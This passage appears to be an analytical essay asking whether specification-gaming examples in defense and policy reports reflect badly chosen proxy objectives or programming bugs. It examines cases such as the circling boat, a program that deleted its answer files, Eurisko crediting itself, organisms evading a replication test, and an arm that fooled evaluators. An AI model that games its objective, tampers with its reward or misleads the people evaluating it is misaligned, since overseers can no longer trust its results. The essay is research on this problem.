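# Specification-gaming examples in defense and policy reports: proxy objective or programming bug?

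## What specification gaming is, and two explanations of it

Specification gaming is behavior by an AI system that satisfies its objective as written but does not do what the designer wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples when they described it for the AI company DeepMind in *Specification gaming* (2020). A handful of these have since appeared in reports that think tanks, military engineers and officials write for security readers.

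Most readers of defense and policy reports will never see the experiments, so their understanding depends largely on how the writer explains them. One explanation is that the system did its job well but somebody had stated the job badly. The other is that somebody made a mistake in the code and can fix it. A defense ministry that blames the code will pay for more testing, while one that blames the way the job was stated has some reason to doubt that testing will be enough.

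### How a system learns from reward

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot that tidies a house as its introductory example. The robot learns to put a mug in the sink by trial and error, without anyone programming the arm movements. A rule scores each attempt, giving a positive number for bringing the mug closer to the sink and a negative number for breaking it. Training then adjusts the robot toward whatever scored higher. This method is called reinforcement learning, and the scoring rule is called the reward function.

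The householder wants a clean house with everything where it belongs, but no sensor measures that. So the designer picks something a camera can measure, such as the amount of visible clutter, and rewards the robot for reducing it. Visible clutter is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. For a while the two improve together, because putting mugs away reduces visible clutter, but the robot can also reduce it by pushing everything under the table.

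Designers usually train a robot first in a simulator, a program that imitates the kitchen, because a simulation often runs much faster than real time. But simulated physics rarely matches the world exactly, as *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) points out. Suppose the simulated floor has a hole in it and the program stops counting any mug that falls through. A robot that drops mugs down the hole will score very well. This is a simulator exploit, a strategy that works only because the simulated world differs from the real one or from its own intended rules.

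When the objective is a reward, researchers often call specification gaming "reward hacking". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses that term only for specification gaming that a model learns during training. It separately studies another form of specification gaming, in which a model exploits loopholes once people are using it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) formalizes the idea using small test worlds made of cells, like a chess board. In each world, the agent receives a reward function, *R*, while a second function, *R\**, is hidden from it and measures what the designers want. Specification gaming is a high *R* with a low *R\**. In one world, the agent should water tomato plants, each of which has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. *R* counts the plants that look watered to the agent, while *R\** counts those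 that are watered. One cell holds a bucket, and an agent standing there with the bucket over its head sees every plant as watered, so it earns the maximum *R* while the tomatoes dry out.

This method works only in toy environments because it requires someone to write *R\** down. Leike and colleagues note that in real applications, *R\** exists only implicitly, in the designer's wishes.

### The proxy explanation and the bug explanation

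According to the proxy explanation, the system optimizes its stated objective well, and the fault is that this objective differs from the intended one. Krakovna and colleagues hold this view, blaming misspecification of the task "rather than any flaw in the [reinforcement learning] algorithm."

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, illustrates the strength of the proxy explanation. The player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. Winning is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing, so researchers commonly use the game score, which also credits killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. Nothing had malfunctioned, and the score counted monsters correctly. The researchers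 could have chosen a better proxy, but they could hardly have done without one.

On the bug explanation, the behavior comes from a coding, simulator or design error that testing finds and engineers repair. Many cases fit this description, and many of those come from digital evolution, a method in which a program generates variants of a solution, keeps the best scorers and varies those again. Lehman and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, "unintended debugging". During development of the video game NERO, released in 2005, players were supposed to put up walls so that evolving robots would learn to go around them. Instead, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up the walls because of a little-known bug in the commercial game engine. After the developers patched the bug, the robots walked around the walls. A patch is a change to the reward, simulator or test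 that prevents one particular exploit or removes the reward for it. A theory of misaligned objectives seems to add little to the explanation of this case.

But some cases fit both explanations. In 1997 Robert Feldt used digital evolution to write control software for the gear that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable that runs to two drums, and the software sets how hard to brake the drums. Candidate programs scored well if they put little mechanical stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but he got nearly perfect solutions almost immediately, even for heavy bombers, and became suspicious of the simulator. The winning programs were commanding a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore calculated no stress and gave the programs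 a perfect score.

The simulator clearly had a bug, an arithmetic overflow. But an engineer writing the controller by hand would have had no reason to request a force that would wreck the aircraft, so the overflow might have stayed in the code unnoticed for years. The search found it by keeping whatever scored highest. A writer can therefore truthfully report either the simulator bug or the optimization that found and used it.

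Krakovna and colleagues try to treat flawed rewards and simulator bugs as one problem. They count the training environment as part of the task specification, so a simulator bug is another false assumption by the designer, "a failure of abstraction". Their real-world parallel is a traffic-routing system whose designers assumed, without ever thinking about it, that the road infrastructure's software had no security holes. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks simulator bugs are irrelevant outside simulators. But if every bug is called a misspecification, an official can't tell from the word what to repair. Dharna and colleagues keep the two apart for this reason. In their account, the researcher changes what earns reward if the reward is flawed, and fixes bugs or enforces previously unstated rules if the environment is too loose. They add that the boundary is "necessarily fuzzy".

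What happens after a patch is better evidence of which explanation fits than the label given to the case. In NERO, one repair fixed the problem. When William Punch worked with physicists on a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search placed all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model had failed to forbid. They patched the model, but the next results broke another physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration. These two cases don't show how often patches work, because Lehman and colleagues picked their anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, asks anyone reporting a case of reward hacking to state whether the behavior persists once the loophole is closed.

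### Five questions to put to a retelling

A policy writer with two lines for an example cannot include all of this. The details the writer keeps determine which explanation the reader gets, and asking five questions about the example shows which one it is.

1. Does the writer name the objective? A reader who never learns what the system was scoring points for cannot see that it scored well.
2. Where does the writer place the fault: in the code, in the objective or in the system? The first answer belongs to the bug explanation and the second to the proxy explanation. The third ("the AI cheated") blames the machine's character, and on its own supports neither.
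3. What remedy follows?
4. When does the writer expect the problem to disappear?
5. Would a more capable system do better or worse?

The two explanations differ most on the last question. If ordinary bugs cause specification gaming, better technology should reduce it. Under the proxy explanation, better technology can make it worse. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification, while a poorer one would miss it and come closer to what the designer intended.

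Recent evidence leans toward the proxy explanation, but it is limited. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the 2017 gridworlds into text and gave them to current language models. Without any extra training, the models earned high visible reward but did worse on the hidden safety objective, and further reinforcement learning widened the gap. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero, a version of it with added reinforcement learning, in 13.9 percent. This comparison covers only one model family, and the two models differ more in the kind of training than in general ability. The survey draws no conclusion about a general effect of scale.

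These two invented sentences describe the same warehouse robot on the same day. The first is "A robot that earned a point for every scan learned to scan one box all day." The second is "A glitch made a robot scan one box all day until engineers fixed the software."

| Question | "A robot that earned a point for every scan..." | "A glitch made a robot scan one box..." |
|---|---|---|
| Objective named? | Yes, the number of scans | No |
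| Place of the fault | The objective: scans stood in for useful work | The code |
| Remedy | Reward something closer to useful work | Repair the software |
| When it disappears | No date; the next measure may have its own loophole | It already has |
| A more capable system | Probably worse, since it would find the trick sooner | No answer, and no hint that ability matters |

Both sentences could be true. Perhaps the software should have rejected repeat scans and failed to. But someone reading only the second sentence could not guess that the robot was succeeding at anything, and would reasonably take the problem for an ordinary malfunction, like a printer fault. Several entries in the first column are also inferences, because readers have to work out the remedy from the sentence themselves.

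### "Poor design" and an open research problem

Both explanations already appeared in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). Its abstract defines accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from "poor design" of AI systems in real use. Someone who reads only this definition will probably think of bugs, because "poor design" sounds like bad workmanship. The introduction describes the causes more fully: designers may specify the wrong objective function, take too little care over the learning process, or commit other implementation errors.

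*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists reward hacking among five open research problems and attributes it to a wrong objective function. It rejects the view that bad objectives simply reflect the incompetence of individual designers, who should choose better ones next time, and argues that general causes make the choice hard for anybody. One cause is imperfect perception: an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes. Another is that a measure can stop tracking the goal once it becomes the target. Bleach consumption may track cleaning quite well until the robot is rewarded for it, at which point the robot can pour bleach down the drain. The chance that some workable hack exists also grows with the complexity of the agent, much as longer programs have more bugs. Finally, the reward has to be stored in a physical device, which a sufficiently capable agent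 could tamper with.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues from examples, mostly hypothetical ones, and claims only that reward hacking "may be a deep and general problem". It also concedes a good deal to the bug explanation. Its opening case is an agent that discovers a buffer overflow, a memory error, in its own reward function. To the agent, the paper says, this is "simply how the environment works". But it later says that very careful engineering might prevent the buffer overflow, through formal verification, testing and isolating the agent from its reward signal, though these methods would not catch every bug. It also allows that such problems might not arise in the relatively simple systems of 2016, or that developers could correct them along the way without much harm. It expects more severe trouble from complicated reward functions and from agents that act over longer periods. "Poor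 design" in the paper's sense therefore includes designs that a competent engineer would also have produced.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

A year later, Leike and colleagues used their two functions to distinguish more clearly between kinds of problems. They called a problem one of specification if *R* and *R\** differ, and one of robustness if the two are identical but the agent still struggles, for instance because the test environment differs slightly from the training environment.

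The three-part version that policy readers know came in 2018, when Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini opened DeepMind's safety research blog on September 27 with a post titled "Building safe artificial intelligence". According to the *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* announcement, they offered specification, robustness and assurance as a useful way to sort current and future work, and expected their views to change. *Safe Machine Learning*, the program of a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, credits the post and defines the terms. Specification means defining the system's purpose, robustness means designing it to withstand perturbations, and assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling its activity before and during operation. The workshop placed reward hacking under specification. The borders between the categories were never very firm, since the workshop put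 the problem of switching an agent off under assurance, while the 2017 gridworlds had treated it as a specification problem.

Security writers adopted DeepMind's scheme. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, cites the post as a source for the categories in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) sorts failures under DeepMind's three headings.

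Classifying reward hacking as a specification problem doesn't quite settle the question in favor of the proxy explanation. Under the 2017 test, a problem is one of specification whenever the two functions differ, whatever the cause. Feldt's overflow made the computed score differ from the wanted one as much as any badly chosen measure could, so it also counts as a specification problem, even though the first step in fixing it is to repair the arithmetic.

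## The original experiments and their documentation

The first written accounts of the laboratory cases vary a good deal in quality. One gives the reward for every time step and the number of training games. Another is a single paragraph about a student competition, published some twenty years after the event. Writers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and at CSET have since drawn on these cases, and their readers cannot easily tell which ones are well documented.

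### A boat that circled for points

In December 2016 the AI company OpenAI was running reinforcement learning experiments on computer games with Universe, its software for training and measuring AI agents. One of the games was CoastRunners, a boat race. Most people try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) explains that OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and so put CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games.

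The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its circle to hit them again just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored more than is possible by completing the course normally, and on average 20 percent more than human players.

The 20 percent figure only compares the agent with human players. OpenAI doesn't say how many people played, how skilled they were, or how many times it trained the agent. The evidence is a clip and a few paragraphs, which show that the behavior happened but give too little detail to rely much on the percentage.

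The post can be read as supporting either explanation. OpenAI gives the proxy explanation when it attributes the behavior to a general difficulty: people often cannot capture exactly what they want an agent to do, so they use "imperfect but easily measured proxies". Two sentences later, it adds that such behavior "contravenes the basic engineering principle that systems should be reliable and predictable". An engineer who remembers mainly this remark will class the boat as unreliable machinery. The post's opening sentence, about algorithms that "break" in surprising ways, encourages that reading. But the boat was reliable in the ordinary sense, since it hit the same three targets lap after lap. The researchers had wrongly guessed what behavior would earn a high score.

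OpenAI does not report a repair or a second run. Besides care in designing reward functions, it recommends research on learning from human demonstrations, on human feedback, and on training across many similar games so that an agent can infer a "common sense" reward for a new one. It claims only that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. It also sees a danger in carrying rewards over from other games, because an agent that has played many racing games with small penalties for leaving the road could wrongly conclude that leaving the road is unimportant where the stakes are higher. OpenAI does not list the obvious patches, such as points for finishing or targets that stay down, which someone who thought of the boat's behavior as a bug would have tried first.

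### Two early retellings of the boat

In their 2020 account for DeepMind, Krakovna and colleagues use the boat as an example of poorly designed reward shaping. Reward shaping means giving an agent some rewards on the way to a goal instead of only at the end. In their version, the agent received "a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the race track", and this reward changed the best strategy from racing to going in circles.

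Shaping rewards don't have this side effect if they are potential-based. The designer assigns every position *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each move:

F = Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where *s′* is the position after the move. (The full version also discounts later rewards.) Suppose the potential is the number of meters the boat has advanced along the course. A boat that moves forward 50 meters earns 50 points and loses them again if it goes back, so a circle that returns it to its starting position earns nothing. The CoastRunners targets, by contrast, pay out on every lap of the lagoon.

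OpenAI's account is slightly different. The score came with the game, and the post mentions no separate reward for finishing that the targets could have supplemented as hints. As far as the post indicates, the score was the whole objective, and OpenAI used it because it seemed a fair measure of racing. The distinction affects the remedy. If the targets were shaping, the designer already has the right reward and can correct the hints with a known formula, but if the score was a substitute for the goal, somebody still has to write the right reward. That is fairly easy for a boat race, because a program can detect a finish line. OpenAI's wider concern was tasks that have no equivalent of a finish line.

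Even so, a reader of Krakovna and colleagues learns what the boat was earning points for and can see that it succeeded. The boat's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, is less helpful. In that entry, *Incident 65*, a description under CSET's classification scheme, one of several the database uses, calls CoastRunners "a plane racing game" in which the AI "flew circles around an island". This description survives in a test copy of the website, where the entry also describes the AI as collecting extras "before proceeding", as if it went on to race afterwards.

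As of August 31, 2026, the live page does not include the plane. According to its description, OpenAI published findings in which the agent "did not act in the way intended to complete a videogame". This is accurate but less informative than the mistaken version, which includes the 20 percent advantage over human players and the neglected race. Readers of the live description could not tell whether the agent had optimized successfully or malfunctioned.

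The AI Incident Database alleges that OpenAI deployed a system "which harmed OpenAI", although OpenAI called the behavior harmless and amusing in a video game. The older of two CSET schemes labels the problem "Specification". The only harm field shown for the newer one, intangible harm of special interest, is marked "no". A machine classifier added labels from a scheme that carries MIT's name, putting the boat under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" and giving the timing as "Post-deployment". Yet the boat was pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it, in an experiment on an internal benchmark. Anyone who counts incidents by these labels will count this one as a deployed system that turned against its owner. The date is also doubtful. The entry gives December 22 in one place and an estimated December 21 in another, and OpenAI published its post on December 21.

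### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies of simulated creatures, made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that moved their joints. For walking, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues recount that he was hoping for clever limbs or snake-like motions. Instead he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which somersaulted to travel farther. A tall creature does move quickly as it falls, so neither the simulator nor the score had malfunctioned. Sims then prevented the exploit by letting each creature settle at the start of the simulation before he rewarded any motion.

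Sims's swimmers and jumpers, by contrast, benefited from what were clearly bugs in the simulator. It calculated motion in small time steps, using a simple method that worked well at ordinary speeds but built up errors at high ones. Creatures that twitched small body parts very fast gained energy from these errors and shot through the water. Some jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, triggering an error in the collision code that threw them into the air. After patches, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed physics. A reader of the sentence "Sims's creatures cheated" therefore can't tell whether the measure was badly chosen or the simulator was broken.

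Peter Krcah later built on this work with a different simulator. He wanted creatures that jumped, so he scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters, but occasionally a run produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah therefore changed the measure to the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures now scored almost ten times as well, and when he watched them he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, so the block that had started lowest was briefly high in the air. Lehman and colleagues do not report a third measure.

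In a similar case, Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot task in which an agent was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one but earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over. They suggest adding conditions, such as requiring the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but warn that a designer can easily miss one.

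### Programs that crashed opponents or deleted the answers

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament in which the students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Most students entered ordinary search programs, but one entered an evolved neural network that could name squares with very large coordinates. Evolution soon favored networks that opened with a move extremely far away, because they won many games. According to Lehman and colleagues, the opposing programs enlarged their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

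The bug was in the opponents' memory handling, which the network's designer did not control. Winning was also a proxy, presumably for skill at the game, and a forfeit counted like any other win. Lehman and colleagues list the case under unintended debugging and do not report a fix. They cite earlier papers on the network method but none on the tournament, so the case depends on a first-hand account published two decades later.

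The example of the deleted answers comes from research on automatic program repair. A tool named GenProg applies digital evolution to a faulty program and scores each variant by the number of tests it passes. In one group of experiments, the score measured how close a variant's output came to the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many variants suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One variant had deleted the text files when it ran. The test function then had nothing to compare, so it gave perfect scores to that variant and all the others.

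Short retellings tend to omit that most of the variants with perfect scores had done nothing to earn them, and that a chance change in a single variant was apparently enough to produce those scores. The account doesn't require the program to have recognized the files as answers or planned to remove them. The summary "The AI deleted the answers to get a perfect score" therefore describes the outcome accurately but misleadingly suggests that the program acted on purpose.

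GenProg also exploited less dramatic gaps in how programs were scored. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order, so the "repaired" program always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. When researchers limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Lehman and colleagues report that in all these cases the researchers changed the score or disallowed certain behavior and eventually got properly repaired programs. This supports the bug explanation, though the number of attempts it took is unknown.

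Charles Ofria's attempts to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication are on record for one experiment, in which he was studying how the organisms cope with high mutation rates. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a time and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to halt their replication in response to those inputs, so the system did not eliminate them.

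He gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. The organisms then evolved to perform the replication-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could replicate faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. Repeating the same test inputs was an ordinary mistake and sensible to correct, but the correction left in place the pressure that had produced the behavior, since faster replicators still left more descendants whenever they passed the test.

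### A paused game and a rule that took credit

In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy built a program that plays old Nintendo games without knowing their rules. One part examines a short recording of Murphy playing and looks for places in the console's memory whose values tend to rise, on the theory that rising values mean progress. The other part tries sequences of button presses and keeps those that raise the same values.

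The program played Tetris very badly. The player is supposed to pack falling blocks into complete rows, but the program never completed one. Murphy thinks it placed blocks as soon as possible, instead of packing them, because each placement earned a few points. When the next block was about to end the game, the program paused the game and left it paused.

The program's objective was a collection of rising memory values. Nobody had told it not to lose, and those values probably explain the pause too. Murphy noticed that the program also paused in another game, Bubble Bobble, when its situation looked bad. He suggested that a paused game probably looks like modest progress because some numbers, such as the position in the background music, keep going up. Pausing helped the program play Bubble Bobble, whereas in the earlier game it only stopped play. The program paused for about a thousand frames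 while it went through possible continuations, then found a good one, unpaused and killed three monsters.

Murphy reported no fix for Tetris. He had considered banning the start button, which pauses the game, but didn't like the idea. His results come from the first run on each game, with settings he had tuned for Super Mario Bros. While writing up the work, he also found a genuine bug in the code that weighted the objectives, and correcting it improved play enormously.

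Murphy presented the work at SIGBOVIK, a conference held every April 1 that features a lot of spoof research. Vice's *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros* noted his clear statement that the research was not fake and found no source that called it a prank.

Eurisko is much older. Douglas Lenat conceived it in 1976 as a program that would discover new concepts and new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide its search. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program stores each concept as a record with named slots, including Worth, a number for the concept's value, and MyCreator, the name of whoever or whatever made it. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* describes how these slots changed as Eurisko played a fleet-design game. On a Worth scale that went up to 1,000, the energy gun started at 500 and fell to 100 as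 the program learned that it was a poor weapon. Every MyCreator slot at first contained Lenat's name, but as Eurisko played, more and more of them contained the name of the heuristic that had produced the concept.

Lists of examples repeat a story in which one heuristic gained a very high worth by entering its own name as a creator of valuable concepts that it had not found. Given the slots, this could work if a heuristic gains credit for good concepts that carry its name, because writing the name is easier than finding the concept. Unlike the boat, which earned its points by the rules of the game, the heuristic altered the records from which the program calculated its score. That comes close to what Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering, in which an agent manipulates the stored form of its objective.

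A programmer could equally call the exploit a permissions error, because a rule should not have been able to edit the credits. But Lenat wanted Eurisko to be able to change itself, so he stored even its control procedure as concepts it could modify. He writes that its changes to its own control code "always resulted in bugs", which he attributes to the program's poor grasp of programming and of learning. Removing its access would have prevented the exploit but also defeated part of the project's purpose. The usual version of the credit story, only a sentence or two long, leaves this out.

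### Seekers that surfed on boxes

The hide-and-seek experiment is much better documented. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes how two teams of simulated agents were trained at OpenAI. At each step, the hiders earn 1 point if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers earn the opposite. Agents lose 10 points for going too far outside the play area, an 18-meter square. For the first 40 percent of each 240-step game, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns anything, which gives the hiders time to prepare. The agents can move and lock boxes and ramps, but no reward depends directly on touching them.

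After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and by about 110 million the hiders had begun dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them. Baker and colleagues expected no further developments, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because an agent can move itself even when it is off the ground, and a box it is gripping moves with it. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

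The reward is hardly a proxy here, since seeing the hiders is the point of the game. If there is a fault, it is in the movement rule, which makes box surfing a simulator exploit, but Baker and colleagues did not report a patch. They present box surfing as the fifth of the six stages of strategy that are the paper's main result. In the discussion, they also list it among cases of agents exploiting "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", along with hiders that ran away from the environment behind boxes. They call for ways to build environments without such "unwanted behaviors". A writer could quote either passage and represent the paper accurately.

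The closest thing to a fix came from the opposing team, the hiders, who learned to lock the boxes. But their reward kept falling even after that. Baker and colleagues think this is because teams of one or two hiders often run out of time to lock all the boxes.

The researchers also trained agents in seven versions of the environment that differed in how much was randomized. All six stages appeared in the three versions with randomly placed interior walls. In the four versions without those walls, the agents reached four stages at most. Removing the walls therefore happened to prevent box surfing, but it also prevented most of the other tool use.

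In another variant, three hiders had to protect 50 pellets of food from two seekers, and the researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation time and walled them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues then varied a penalty for hiders that came too close to the outer walls. Without the penalty, the behavior emerged in half the training time. When the penalty applied for the whole game, it took twice as long, and the hiders learned to stay near the center and push the seekers with a long box. Some form of the trap appeared every time. The researchers were not trying to eliminate it, so this was not a failed fix, but few anecdotes include even this much variation in the reward.

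### An arm that only seemed to grasp

Human feedback was one of the remedies OpenAI had suggested for the boat. Six months later Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, presented a method in which nobody has to write a reward function. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that account for these choices. It treats the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

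P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If clip 1 is one point ahead it is 73 percent, and if it is two points ahead, 88 percent. The agent trains on the predicted rewards while people go on comparing new clips of its behavior.

Training on human preferences replaces one proxy with another, namely how a short clip looks to the person watching. OpenAI's 2017 post about the method, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The post also describes how this was fixed. Krakovna and colleagues credit the example to the paper by Christiano and colleagues, but the main text of that paper covers other tasks.

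OpenAI added thick white lines to the picture so that the evaluators could judge depth more easily. It claims only to have addressed "this particular problem", and it gives no figures for how often the arm only appeared to grasp the object before or after the change. OpenAI's post describes agents that "trick the evaluators", and the DeepMind account describes an agent that "learned to fool" one. Both phrases suggest an intention to deceive, which the experiment gives no reason to assume. Training favored whatever behavior won the comparisons, and from that camera angle a hand in front of the object looked like a grasp.

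In a related test in the same paper, Christiano and colleagues compared giving all the feedback at the beginning of training with giving it throughout. When the feedback came only at the beginning, the predictor for Pong, a simple table-tennis game, sometimes learned that losing points was bad without learning that scoring points was good. The agent then kept the ball in play, repeating the same sequence of shots endlessly. They conclude that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent changes. A program supplied the preferences in this test, which makes the experiment better controlled but less informative about human evaluators.

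### How far anecdotes can go

| Case | Objective | Exploit | What happened next | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | Game score | Circling through three reappearing targets | No repair reported | Company post with a clip |
| Falling creatures | Average ground speed | Growing tall and toppling | Time to settle before scoring | Anecdote about a published 1994 project |
| Tic-tac-toe | Wins | Distant moves that crashed opponents | No repair reported | First-hand anecdote, two decades later |
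| Deleted answers | Closeness to stored output | Deleting the stored files | Changed scores or banned behavior | Anecdote with a citation |
| Paused Tetris | Memory values that rose in human play | Pausing just before defeat | No repair reported | One run, at a half-joking conference |
| Eurisko | Worth score | Rule that claimed credit | Missing from the usual story | Brief retellings; the 1983 article explains the slots |
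| Box surfing | Keeping hiders in sight | Riding a box to the shelter | No patch; hiders locked the boxes | Paper with three runs and public code |
| Grasping arm | Evaluators' choices between clips | Hand between camera and object | Lines to show depth | Company post, no figures |

One well-documented case is enough to refute the idea that a program can only do what its designer had in mind. To estimate how common such cases are, we would also need to know how many experiments researchers ran and in how many of them anyone checked for exploits. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered roughly 60 examples by 2020, and Lehman and colleagues present 32 anecdotes, but neither collection gives those figures. Some of the 32 anecdotes are also not specification gaming, because two of the four categories cover solutions that were better than expected and solutions that resembled biology.

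The researchers do give impressions of how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues think that the gap between what people meant to select and what they selected is "likely the most common way" digital evolution surprises its practitioners. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, a post about the hide-and-seek work, reports that agents exploit the environment or the physics engine "quite often". People who build such systems deserve some trust on this, but these are still opinions about what they happened to notice.

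It is hard to tell in which direction the collections are biased. People are more likely to repeat a funny case than one where a score is slightly too high. In one funny case, an optimizer designed a set of lenses that outperformed the best published solutions by a factor of two but included a lens more than 20 meters thick. But Lehman and colleagues observe that researchers usually treat exploits as obstacles, fix the bug and move on, so most cases have never appeared in print. The collections also omit exploits that nobody noticed.

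The stories that Lehman and colleagues collected had circulated by word of mouth, which they describe as prone to error and loss. They tried to correct for this by asking for first-hand accounts and checking facts. They also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once one knows the outcome. That bias probably favors the bug explanation, because a reader who already knows that the towers will fall over may well think a careful programmer would have expected it.

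Most accounts also stop at the first repair, so readers cannot tell whether repairs last. It would help to compare the same system trained with and without the remedy, as Christiano and colleagues did with Pong.

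## The Center for a New American Security: reports of 2018 and 2026

CNAS is a bipartisan think tank that writes for people who make or advise on security policy, few of whom build software. In the preface to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, introduced it as a primer on "the AI language and ideas policymakers need to know". He began with *Metropolis* and *The Terminator* because he thought films and television had shaped public opinion about intelligent machines for decades. At a briefing that March, CNAS had observed that people were asking less about what AI would mean for national security than for medicine, transportation and finance (CNAS, 2018). Five bullet points in the primer may therefore have been the first description of specification gaming that many of its readers saw. The Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable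 Artificial Intelligence and International Security* attributes a line from the primer to Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz.

### Side effects and reward hacking

According to CNAS, a badly specified goal can lead a learning system to produce flawed results in two ways. If the goal leaves out something important, pursuing it may cause harm as a side effect. The primer's example is a thought experiment from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", in which a cleaning robot knocks over a vase but still cleans the room. The second way is reward hacking, in which the machine "technically meets its goal" but not in the way its designer wanted, as when a boat circles for points and never finishes the race.

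The primer's real-world example of a side effect is harder to classify. Independent researchers had claimed that YouTube's recommendation algorithm pushed viewers toward extremist videos because such videos kept them watching. CNAS qualifies this claim with "if true" and describes the algorithm's goal first as viewing time and then as ad revenue. If YouTube wanted only revenue, the algorithm delivered it, and steering viewers toward extremist videos was a side effect. But if YouTube wanted people to find videos worth watching, and used viewing time to measure that, the algorithm was gaming the measure.

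In both categories, the fault is in the goal, as in the proxy explanation. CNAS is less clear about the vase, writing that the robot broke it because "it was not programmed to avoid doing so", which sounds like a missing line of code. Adding that line would protect the vase but not other objects, such as a lamp beside it.

CNAS also quotes Lehman and colleagues' observation that it is often simpler for evolution "to exploit loopholes in the quantitative measure" than to achieve what the researcher wanted. This gives policymakers a reason to expect specification gaming even when designers are careful, because a search that keeps whatever scores well will tend to find the easy route first. However, the CNAS primer describes Lehman and colleagues' paper, a selection of favorite anecdotes, as a "comprehensive survey" by 50 AI researchers, and it omits the paper's distinction between badly chosen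 measures and exploited software bugs.

### The five examples against their sources

The first of the five questions asks whether the writer names the objective. The primer's five examples differ a good deal on this.

| Example | Goal as the primer gives it | What the system was scored on |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Never losing | Memory values that rose while a person played |
| Falling creatures | "Movement goals" | Ground speed in one project, height in another |
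| "Naval strategy game" | A top score among rules | A Worth number stored with each rule |
| Boat | Points | Points |
| Deleted files | Matching the "correct" answers | Closeness to the stored output |

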